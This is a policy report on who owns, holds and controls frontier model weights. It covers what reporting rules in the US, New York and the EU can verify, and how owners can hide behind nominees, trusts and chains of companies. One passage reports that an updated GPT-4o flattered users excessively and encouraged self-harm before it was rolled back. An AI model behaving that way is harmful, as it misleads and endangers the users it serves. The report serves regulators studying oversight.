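# Who controls frontier model weights: what ownership and custody reporting can verify

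## What does it mean to own, hold or control a model's weights?

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers it learns in training. A chatbot turns a user's text into numbers and combines them with its weights, through many billions of multiplications and additions, to predict the next piece of text. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The weights then normally stay fixed, and the developer stores them as ordinary computer files. Anyone with a usable copy of those files, plus suitable software and chips, can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

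The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in bill A. 9449, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model transforms inputs into outputs. The act covers only frontier models, roughly the most capable ones, and sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations of training, including any later rounds of training after the first.

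Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models closed, so customers send questions over the internet and get answers back but never receive the files. Other companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and these are usually called open weights. The French company Mistral released its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 this way in late October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

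Governments want to know who has such files because a model's safeguards may not survive once someone else has its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who has the weights can switch off the filters a developer places around a model, and that enough further training can undo the model's own refusals. The New York text describes the kind of harm legislators fear, which is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage resulting from, for example, expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. Governments also worry that a foreign state could steal the weights and get the model without paying for its very expensive training run. After an accident or an attack,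 investigators need to find out whose copy was involved, which Casper and colleagues expect to be harder when a model has been modified and redistributed many times, often across borders.

### The files and the machines that run them

Companies with closed models rarely publish the size of their weight files, so the best measurements come from open models. These are a useful guide because the gap between open and closed models is small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

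One of the largest open models is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and was published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 27 July 2026. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models, and ahead of every other model tested. Most open models are much smaller. The three other recent ones that Yuan, Xi and Liu simulated alongside Kimi K3 in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) have 284 billion, 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights.

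Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at about four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The full download is slightly larger. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports 1,560,936,091,448 bytes in 96 files, or about 1.56 terabytes. Sandisk (2026) sells portable drives that hold up to four terabytes and read at up to 2,000 megabytes a second. One of these drives can hold two complete copies of Kimi K3, and at that speed a copy could be read from it in thirteen minutes, though writing the files to the drive may take longer. A closed model might well be several times larger. Ten trillion weights would take up five terabytes at four bits each and fit on two drives. At sixteen bits each, a common format before compression, they would take up twenty terabytes and need five drives.

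A model's weights are only numbers, and running the model also requires a program that combines them in the right order. For Kimi K3 that program is free. vLLM, a widely used package for running language models, supported the model on the day of release, after the vLLM team adapted the package to several unusual features of the model's design. No such package would be available for a stolen closed model, so the thief would also have to steal the developer's code or reconstruct it.

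Running the model also requires suitable chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, or sixteen of the B200, which has less memory. These are expensive, but users can rent them, and older chips also work. Hyperstack's engineers ran the model on 32 rented H100 chips for $64 an hour, and it was answering questions eleven minutes after they started the software. In *The Ingestion Tax*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K3 on a single Apple M5 Max with 128 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from a solid-state drive as needed. It produced one token, a word or a fragment of one, every 1.87 seconds. At that rate a page of text takes around twenty minutes, which is too slow for most commercial uses but workable for a patient person with a single question.

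Hardware limits how fast a holder can use a model and how many people the holder can serve more than it limits whether the holder can use the model at all.

### Four roles

Owning, holding and controlling a model's weights are often separate, whereas the person with a bicycle in their shed usually does all three. An invented company illustrates how separate they can be.

Tern Labs trains a model and is the legal owner of its weights. Its legal rights let it license the weights, sell them and sue a person who takes them. The law is not fully settled on which rights these are. Copyright may not protect numbers produced by a machine, and developers rely heavily on trade-secret law and contracts.

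Tern Holdings, a company in another country with no staff and no other business, owns all the shares in Tern Labs. A retired shipowner called Lind owns 70 per cent of Tern Holdings. This makes Lind the beneficial owner of Tern Labs, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names appear on paper. Definitions vary in their details. A person can also control a company with few shares, through special voting rights or a right to appoint directors. The New York text refers to "persons or entities" that beneficially own a stake, so the list could name another company instead of a person.

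Tern Labs has no data centre, so it pays a cloud firm, Baycloud, to store the weights and run the model for the public. It has also licensed the model to a defence ministry, which insisted on keeping a copy on its own machines, cut off from the internet. Baycloud and the ministry both hold the weights without owning them.

The remaining role belongs to whoever can unlock the files. Tern Labs encrypts the copy on Baycloud's disks so that only someone with a secret key can read it. A contractor, Rook Security, holds the keys and administers the servers. A Baycloud employee who stole the disks could not read the 1.5 terabytes of data on them without a key. While the model is running, however, the chips generally work on the unencrypted numbers, and a person with sufficient rights over the machine can read them from memory, although some newer chips can prevent even administrators from doing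 so. Whether Baycloud has a usable copy in the full sense depends on what its staff can reach while the model runs and on whether Rook cooperates.

| Role | What it gives | In the example | Where a regulator would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | The right to license, sell and sue | Tern Labs | Ownership report |
| Beneficial owner | Ultimate ownership or control of the company | Lind, through Tern Holdings | Ownership report |
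| Holder of a copy | The files | Baycloud; the defence ministry | Custody record |
| Holder of keys or administrator rights | The power to unlock, read, copy or delete the files | Rook Security; the ministry's own administrators | Custody record, if it covers access as well as location |

Control has no row of its own because the word has two meanings here. In company law it means the power to direct a company, which Lind has. The New York text uses this sense when it defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. Control can also mean the practical ability to run, change, copy or delete the model. An administrator on Rook's night shift has this ability and can use it without anyone's approval. Lind does not have it, but could replace the directors of Tern Labs, who could then instruct Rook to hand over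 the keys. This might take weeks.

Tern Labs gave up some practical control when it delivered the ministry's copy. It can cancel the licence, but it cannot delete the file from the ministry's server. Casper and colleagues describe two real cases, both involving OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI has also published an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could stop offering it but could not reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

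### Ownership reports and custody records

Ownership reporting tells a regulator who owns a company. The company usually files the names of everyone whose stake exceeds a set percentage, and files again when the names change. The New York text would require this of large developers, with a threshold of five per cent for privately held companies. Custody reporting covers the item itself, like the records hospitals keep for morphine. It shows who has the item, where it is, and every transfer, loss or destruction since the record began.

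Ownership and custody can change independently. If Lind sells the 70 per cent to a foreign investment fund, Tern Labs has a new beneficial owner and must update its ownership report, even though the weights have not moved. If Tern Labs then sends the ministry a second copy for a backup site, the custody record needs a new line but the ownership report does not change. An official who read only the ownership report would know about the fund but not the backup site, while one who read only the custody record would know the address of every server but could miss the change in who controls the appointment of Tern's directors.

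A custody record shows where a model could do harm, since it can do harm only where there is a copy. But the people on that record mostly act on instructions, and an ownership report helps to show where those instructions may come from. Regulators could rely on the ownership report alone, and hold the owner responsible for the rest, as long as the owner knows where the copies are. The owner of an open model cannot know this. Moonshot AI, for example, licenses both the code and weights of Kimi K3 under its own licence, according to the *Kimi K3* model card, so it is clear whom to ask for permission, but nobody could list everyone who has the files.

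### Possession and exclusive possession

For a closed model, such a list is at least conceivable, and a regulator might reasonably ask Tern Labs for one. But the list would be hard to check, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and unchanged, and the owner can keep using it for years without noticing the theft.

Copying is also part of normal operation. In Hyperstack's test, each of four machines needed all of Kimi K3 on its own disk before it could load its quarter of the model, so after about 32 minutes of downloading the engineers had four complete copies, 6.24 terabytes in all. A public service with a thousand such machines set up the same way would have a thousand complete, legitimate copies, and would create or delete some whenever it added or retired a machine. Backups add more. The staff of a large developer may not know exactly how many copies exist on a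 given day.

Showing that a developer has the weights is comparatively easy. Tern Labs can run the model in front of an inspector, or compute a short checksum from its files and match it against one it filed earlier. If it does not want to reveal the files, it can use more sophisticated methods. None of these methods can show exclusive possession, meaning that nobody outside a stated list has a copy. Verifying that would require knowing what is on every disk in the world, including those of people who would lie about it. Tern Labs can truthfully sign a statement that it knows of five copies, but it cannot rule out others.

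Servers can log each time someone reads the weight files, and an inspector can check the logs for unexplained reads, which would be indirect evidence of copying. The logs cover only the machines that keep them, and an administrator with enough rights may be able to alter them, which brings the matter back to Rook Security. The size of the files also helps a little. Sending 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second and a day and a half over one of a hundred megabits, which gives someone watching the network time to notice. This protection weakens as connections get faster (each of Hyperstack's machines was receiving more than six gigabits a second), and it disappears if the thief has a portable drive and a few minutes alone with the server.

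A copy can also differ from the original. A holder can compress the weights from sixteen bits each to four, which shrinks the files to about a quarter of their size and often reduces the model's ability only slightly. A holder can also train the model a bit further on new material. Either step changes nearly every byte, so the checksum Tern Labs filed with its regulator would no longer match. The result may still be Tern's model for practical purposes, running on a machine that appears in nobody's records.

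## What must developers report about who owns and holds their models?

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Secretary of Commerce to obtain regular reports from developers on "the ownership and possession of the model weights" of the most capable models. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later. Since then, different officials have pursued ownership and possession separately. Export officials have looked at where models go and who may use them, while legislators in Albany and Washington have looked at who owns the companies that train them.

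### Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly reports

Section 4.2 of the order applied to companies that were developing, or showed they intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or could easily be modified to do so. Models with safeguards still met the definition. Until Commerce set technical criteria, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

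These companies had to report on their training activities, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and digital measures protecting the weights.

The order did not define possession. On a narrow reading, Tern Labs, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, could have reported that it owned and possessed its weights. On a broader reading, it would also have had to name Baycloud, which hosts the model, and the defence ministry, which has a copy on its own machines. Either way, only Tern Labs would have had to report, because the duty applied to companies that develop models and not to others that hold them.

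The order treated computing clusters differently. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to report it, along with its location and total computing power. If the same rule had applied to weights, Baycloud and the ministry would also have had to file reports, and an official could have compared those reports with Tern's.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence suppliers, sent developers a pilot survey in early 2024. The act protects information that companies supply in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the survey gave the bureau a usable list of who holds the models.

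In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reporting permanent. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin, explains that companies would tell the bureau each quarter about any model above 10^26 operations, and any cluster above a set size, that they were working on or planned to work on in the next six months. The bureau would then send follow-up questions. The quarterly notice would have shown only that a company was training a large model. The follow-up questions, which repeated the order's topics, covered ownership and possession, so the scheme's value as a custody record would have depended on how the bureau worded them and how fully companies answered.

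According to AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies that collected its copy of the proposal in mid-November, companies with nothing to report would also have had to confirm this every quarter. Officials could then have distinguished them from companies that had failed to report. Commerce had not adopted the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order, and the quarterly reports never began. The revocation cancelled the instruction to Commerce but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports without going back to Congress.

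### The export rule for closed weights

A week before the revocation, the same bureau had issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing conditions for exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Anyone exporting an item on the US control list may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination and the recipient. The rule added the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to that list, under the code 4E091. It did not cover open weights.

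According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to organisations and countries that accepted security conditions. A developer could store weights abroad without an individual licence only if the company storing them and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in the United States or one of eighteen partners, such as Britain and Japan. The data centre also had to meet security requirements. If Baycloud belonged to a group based in the Gulf, Tern Labs would have needed a licence to store its weights with Baycloud, and would probably not have got one.

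This would have given officials some information about custody. An application for an export licence names the item, the recipient and the destination, and exporters must keep records of their shipments for five years. But those records would have covered only copies sent abroad. Tern could have put copies in twenty American data centres, or given one to an American contractor with a foreign owner, without applying for anything, and nobody would have had to count the copies.

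The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, gave enforcement staff that instruction. The weights control remained in the regulations, however.

The bureau's published agenda promised to rescind parts of the rule and issue something more streamlined. The bureau sent a draft to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes the draft as a chip rule that would have required US approval for exports anywhere in the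 world. Commerce had called the Biden rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people who knew the draft told Reuters that it seemed quite burdensome too (Freifeld, 2026). A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration.

An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the 2025 rule, including the weights code, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule focuses on computing power. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

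A data centre operator therefore has a strong reason to find out who owns its customers. But the threshold is roughly 760 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and Hyperstack's engineers needed only 32 to run Kimi K3. A company in China that had stolen an American model could rent enough chips to run it and stay far below the threshold, and the chip rule would not require anyone to ask where the weights came from.

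### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In June, Commerce used another method to control models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Reuters (2026) saw a copy of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a fear that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

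The letter required a licence for any export of the models and treated a foreigner's use of them over the internet as an export. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries. Commerce did not rely on the dormant weights code. Mayer Brown considers both the letter's worldwide reach and its treatment of online access unprecedented. The bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website.

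Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that export law applies more clearly to copies of a model's weights than to access to a running model. Under the export regulations, technology counts as exported to a foreigner inside the United States when somebody "releases" it to them, which normally means revealing it. A user who only reads the model's answers never sees the weights, so it is hard to say that anyone has released them. An employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive the technology. The government might reply that a user can extract some of the model's ability by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

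Commerce eased the order within two weeks. On 26 June a second letter dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued to have the order set aside. Kessler later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order beforehand and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

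The annex is the closest thing to an official list of a model's users in any of these episodes. Mayer Brown notes that another developer, which launched models the same day, limited them to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave the government the partners' names. Both lists show who had permission to use a model, but neither would show how many copies of the weights the developer or its cloud providers kept, or where. Anthropic's list also lost its legal purpose four days after Commerce drew it up.

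### New York's disclosure statement

New York's legislature chose to require reporting on ownership. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the RAISE Act, comes into force on 1 January 2027. The section has six subdivisions (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

Subdivision 1 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The act defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. The bar would seem to apply to a Californian company with New York customers.

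Under subdivision 2, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services sets the form of the statement. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or any of the reported information changes materially. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", a phrase the office might use to ask about hosts and copies. A developer could object that the legislature listed the contents in the next subdivision and included neither hosts nor copies.

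Subdivision 3 requires the developer to report every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices, three contact people, and its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns five per cent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If either company is publicly traded, the developer needs to list only owners of fifty per cent or more.

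Tern Labs is private, so its statement should name both Tern Holdings and Lind, who owns 70 per cent of the holding company. If ten investors each own three per cent of the rest, none of them would appear, even if they always vote together. Under the five-year rule, if Lind sells to a foreign fund, the next statement would list the fund as an owner and Lind as a former one, even if the sale came shortly before the filing.

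The fifty per cent threshold for public companies is understandable because federal securities law already requires anyone with more than five per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the stake, so New York's officials can look those holders up. The section leaves unclear whether an "interest" is measured in shares or votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns around 13 per cent of Meta's shares but controls around 60 per cent of its votes, so Meta would list him if the office counts votes and no one if it counts shares. It is also unclear which threshold applies to a private subsidiary of a listed company, since it meets the conditions for both.

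A developer must renew its statement when a model changes owner, but subdivision 3 does not require it to name the buyer. Suppose Tern Labs sells its model outright to a data-analysis company. Tern's renewed statement would again list Tern's own names, offices, contacts and shareholders. The buyer would have to file only if it is a large frontier developer itself, and the act reserves that term for companies that train frontier models. Officials could therefore learn that the model had been sold without learning who bought it, unless the office's form has a space for the buyer's name. Tern would not have to renew its statement if it gave the defence ministry a second copy of the model.

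Subdivision 4 divides the running costs among the developers. Subdivision 5 sets the penalty, after notice and a hearing, at $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or fails to correct false information, plus any assessments it owes. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1,000 is about one minute's revenue, and a year of default would cost $365,000. The ban in subdivision 1 could matter more than the fine if a court were willing to enforce it. The section does not provide for checking the statement against other records, so the penalty for false information depends on someone discovering the error by other means.

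Under subdivision 6, the office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It does not have to name the developers' owners.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal version of the New York section, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and its sponsors have since revised it. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) repeats New York's ownership rules almost word for word, including the thresholds of five and fifty per cent and the five-year period for former owners.

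The changes mostly make the duty stricter. Developers would renew their registration every year, and no later than the day a model changes owner. The daily penalty would rise to $10,000, and either the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could sue to collect it. The registration duty would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. This would cover a company that spends heavily on training but sells little, which New York's revenue test would miss.

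The bill would also create a public federal registry, run by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Like New York's, it would list the companies that have filed. Their owners' names would go to the Under Secretary, and the bill neither requires nor forbids publishing them.

Several other clauses relate to who holds the weights. A large developer would have to publish how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows its published safety framework. The auditor could see any records reasonably necessary for the audit. If Tern Labs kept a register of copies of its weights, an auditor could probably inspect it, but the registration and audit clauses do not require Tern to keep one.

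Developers would also have to publish a report before deploying a new or substantially changed model. The bill lists releasing the weights as an example of a substantial change, so making a closed model open could require a report. For a confidential deal with a defence ministry, the developer would report to the Under Secretary first and to the public later. The report covers the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but not who receives it. Once Tern had reported the model, it would not need a new report to deliver the same version to another ministry.

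According to its sponsors' summary, the federal bill would displace state laws including New York's RAISE Act. If Congress passed the bill in that form, New York's requirement for ownership statements might not last long.

### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act focuses much more on models than on their developers' shareholders. Since August 2025, its rules for general-purpose models have applied to the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. These requirements do not include naming the provider's beneficial owners.

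The provider must also keep technical documentation and hand it over if the Commission's AI Office asks. The documentation includes the model's architecture, number of weights, licence, release date and methods of distribution. A developer might write that customers reach the model through its own service and two cloud companies, which gives an official some idea of who probably holds the weights. The developer need not say how many copies there are or which buildings they are in.

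A voluntary code of practice under the act goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to keeping a secure internal register of every device and location where they store weights they have not made public. This register closely resembles the custody record described in the previous section. Developers do not routinely file it, but the Commission could legally obtain it by demanding further information when needed to check compliance. The register would still omit copies on a licensee's own machines unless the developer chose to include them.

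China published draft export controls on AI technology in October 2026. Export controls apply at the border, so officials could use them to learn about some of the models that Chinese developers send abroad, but would not get a record of copies that stay in China.

### Which facts each rule covers

The table shows whether officials would receive each fact. The entries for New York and the FRONTIER Act are based on the written text, and the offices in charge could add questions. The table omits the Chinese draft because it would probably add information only about exports.

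| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Owner | Holders | Number of copies | Location | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal | Order revoked January 2025; proposal never adopted | Yes, of the weights | Yes, but "possession" undefined | No | No, only for computing clusters | No separate duty |
| 2025 export rule | Never enforced; weights control removed November 2026 | Recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent | Recipients abroad | No | Abroad only | Exports and onward transfers abroad |
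| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Lifted after 18 days | No | Approved users, not holders | No | No | Licence for exports, including foreign access |
| New York section 1428 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Yes, of the developer | No | No | Company offices only | Sale of the model triggers renewal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Before Congress, since revised | Yes, of the developer | No | No | Company offices only | Sale triggers renewal; public release can trigger a report |
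| EU AI Act | In force | Provider only, not its shareholders | Indirectly, through methods of distribution | No | No | Release date and methods of distribution |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | No | Internal register, available on demand | Could be worked out from the register | Internal register, available on demand | No separate duty |

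## How can the people behind a company stay hidden?

New York's disclosure statement and the federal registration modelled on it work only if a developer knows who its owners are and names them honestly. Someone who wants to control an AI company can stay out of its filings in two ways. The company can file a false name, which an investigator can prove false by finding the right document. Or it can file a truthful report that omits the person, because the rule counts shares and the person's power comes from something else.

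Suppose an investor called Varga wants to control Tern Labs, the invented developer from the earlier sections, but has ties to a foreign army and wants to stay off the list. Lind is willing to sell. Varga can use several methods, all of which also have ordinary, lawful uses.

### Nominees and split stakes

A nominee holds shares or a director's seat for somebody else. In a private agreement, the nominee promises to vote as that person instructs, pass on any dividends and hand over the shares on request. The share register shows only the nominee's name. *Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, lists nominee directors and shareholders among the services offered by incorporation agents, the firms that set up companies for a fee.

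Varga would still be the beneficial owner in law, so an accurate statement would name Varga. But Tern's directors may not know about the agreement, in which case they would file a false statement in good faith.

A reporting threshold makes nominees more effective at hiding an owner. New York's threshold for private companies is five per cent, so if a 20 per cent stake were split equally among five nominees, none of their names would reach the regulator. A single nominee holding all 20 per cent would have to be reported, and an official could at least question that person.

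Varga needs more than half of the votes to be sure of always winning. With a reporting threshold of 25 per cent, three nominees holding 17 per cent each are enough. With a threshold of five per cent, Varga needs eleven. Eleven nominees cost more than three and are less likely to keep the secret, but an agent who supplies nominees for a living could probably find them.

Splitting a stake also works without nominees if several small investors agree to vote together. US securities law adds together the stakes of investors who make such an agreement, but somebody first has to find out about it.

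### Chains of companies

Suppose Varga owns 60 per cent of Alder, Alder owns 60 per cent of Birch, and Birch owns 60 per cent of Tern Labs. Varga's share of Tern's profits is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent. If a rule sets the reporting threshold at 25 per cent and calculates indirect stakes by multiplying the holdings, Tern can truthfully leave Varga off its report.

Yet Varga controls every company in the chain. With 60 per cent of the votes at Alder, Varga chooses its directors. They use Alder's votes to choose Birch's directors, who cast 60 per cent of the votes at Tern. An outsider who bought the other 40 per cent of Tern directly would appear on the report as Tern's largest owner, even though Birch could outvote that person on everything a simple majority decides.

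| Reporting line | 60 per cent links that bring the top owner's multiplied share below the line | Nominees needed to hold 51 per cent below the line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 (36 per cent) | 2 |
| 25 per cent | 3 (21.6 per cent) | 3 |
| 5 per cent | 6 (4.7 per cent) | 11 |

A regulator can test each link separately instead of multiplying the stakes along the chain. Anyone with a majority of Alder then counts as holding everything Alder holds, so Varga counts as a 60 per cent owner of Tern. This test misses Varga's control if Varga keeps only 45 per cent of Alder and the other shareholders are numerous and rarely vote, because Varga would still win most votes there without a majority stake.

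Borders also make the owner harder to trace, however the regulator calculates ownership. If the three companies are in three countries, an official in Albany has to learn about Alder from the authorities where Birch is registered, and then about Varga from the authorities where Alder is registered. Findley and colleagues point out that police powers stop at the border, while the company, its owner and the agent who formed it may all be in different countries. If the agent never asked who the customer was, a request to foreign authorities will not produce the name.

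### Trusts and control by contract

In a trust, one person hands assets to a trustee, who becomes their legal owner but must use them for the benefit of others. If Varga put the Tern shares into a trust, the share register would name the trustee, often a professional firm. Many trusts let the trustee decide how much each beneficiary receives, so no beneficiary has a fixed percentage to compare with a reporting threshold. Varga may no longer own the shares but still have influence, through a letter of wishes to the trustee or a friend with the power to dismiss the trustee. A regulator who asks only about shareholders will learn only who the trustee is, and so has to ask about everyone with a role in the trust.

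Trusts can also separate control from ownership openly. In 2023 Anthropic described a trust whose trustees would have no financial stake in the company but would appoint a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A list of shareholders who own more than five per cent of a company could leave out the people who choose most of its board.

Chinese technology companies have used contracts to separate control from ownership on a very large scale. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent raised money abroad through a structure called a variable interest entity. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own a company in China that has the necessary licences. Foreign investors buy shares in a different company, typically registered in the Cayman Islands. A Chinese subsidiary of the Cayman company then signs contracts with the licensed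 company and its shareholders, which give the Cayman company control without owning any of the licensed company's shares. These contracts usually include service fees that absorb most of the profits, an option to buy the shares, a pledge of the shares as security, and a power of attorney over the shareholders' votes.

Every percentage in such a structure can be accurate. If the group is listed on a stock exchange, the arrangement is also public, because accounting rules require the Cayman company to include the licensed company in its accounts. A private group could sign the same contracts and publish nothing. Varga could also lend Tern Labs more than Tern Labs can repay, and take an option on its shares and a veto over its directors as security. Ordinary lenders sometimes get similar rights, so a rule that treated every such lender as an owner would produce long and mostly useless lists.

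### What incorporation agents ask their customers

The devices are easier to use when the companies cannot be traced to anybody. In 2011 and 2012, Findley and colleagues tested how hard such companies were to obtain. They used Google searches to find 3,773 incorporation agents in 182 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, and sent 7,466 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted to form a company, mentioned tax, liability and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the agent would need. Under international standards, agents should establish who their customers are. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if the agent asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government-issued photo ID.

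Of the agents' replies, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none at all. Many agents never answered, so only about one email in twelve led to an offer of an untraceable company in the international sample, and about one in eleven in the American one. A persistent customer could send that many emails in an afternoon. To check whether some agents had stayed silent out of caution, the researchers wrote again to those who had not answered, asking only whether they were still in business, and more than nine in ten did not reply.

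Anonymous companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich or developing countries, though Findley and colleagues, like most policymakers, had expected the opposite. A customer would have had to write to about 25 agents in tax havens to get an anonymous offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. Only ten of the 1,722 agents in the American sample asked for notarised documents. Agents in Jersey and the Cayman Islands never offered an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues attribute near-perfect records like these to governments that license and audit incorporation agents, which suggests that identity checks can work when somebody inspects the agents who carry them out.

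The researchers randomly varied the emails to see what would make agents more careful. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. Another came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. They chose this profile because official guidance treats it as a terrorist-financing risk.

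| Customer, international sample | Emails that led to an anonymous offer | Emails that led to a request for certified identification |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 per cent | 18.9 per cent |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 per cent | 15.2 per cent |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 5.4 per cent | 15.3 per cent |
| Offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0 per cent | 14.2 per cent |

Fewer agents answered the apparently corrupt customer than the baseline customer. Among agents who replied, 33 per cent asked the apparently corrupt customer for certified identification, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline, although international guidance calls for extra scrutiny of the former. These counts support a milder reading than the authors' conclusion that an obvious corruption risk reduced compliance. Offering extra money had a clearer effect on how many agents asked for certified documents, but it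 did not lead to more anonymous offers.

Telling agents about the international rule, or about penalties from the body behind it, made no real difference. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service cut offers of anonymous incorporation from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Agents seem to have responded to the Internal Revenue Service because they might actually have to deal with it.

The researchers never bought a company, so some agents might have asked for a passport at payment. The emails are also old. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a repeat in 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000 requests, and compare the results with a record of changes in each country's written rules.

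### Front companies and restricted chips

In AI, the best-documented use of intermediary companies is to buy advanced chips that American law keeps out of China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted five prosecutions by the start of December 2026. The accounts below are prosecutors' allegations.

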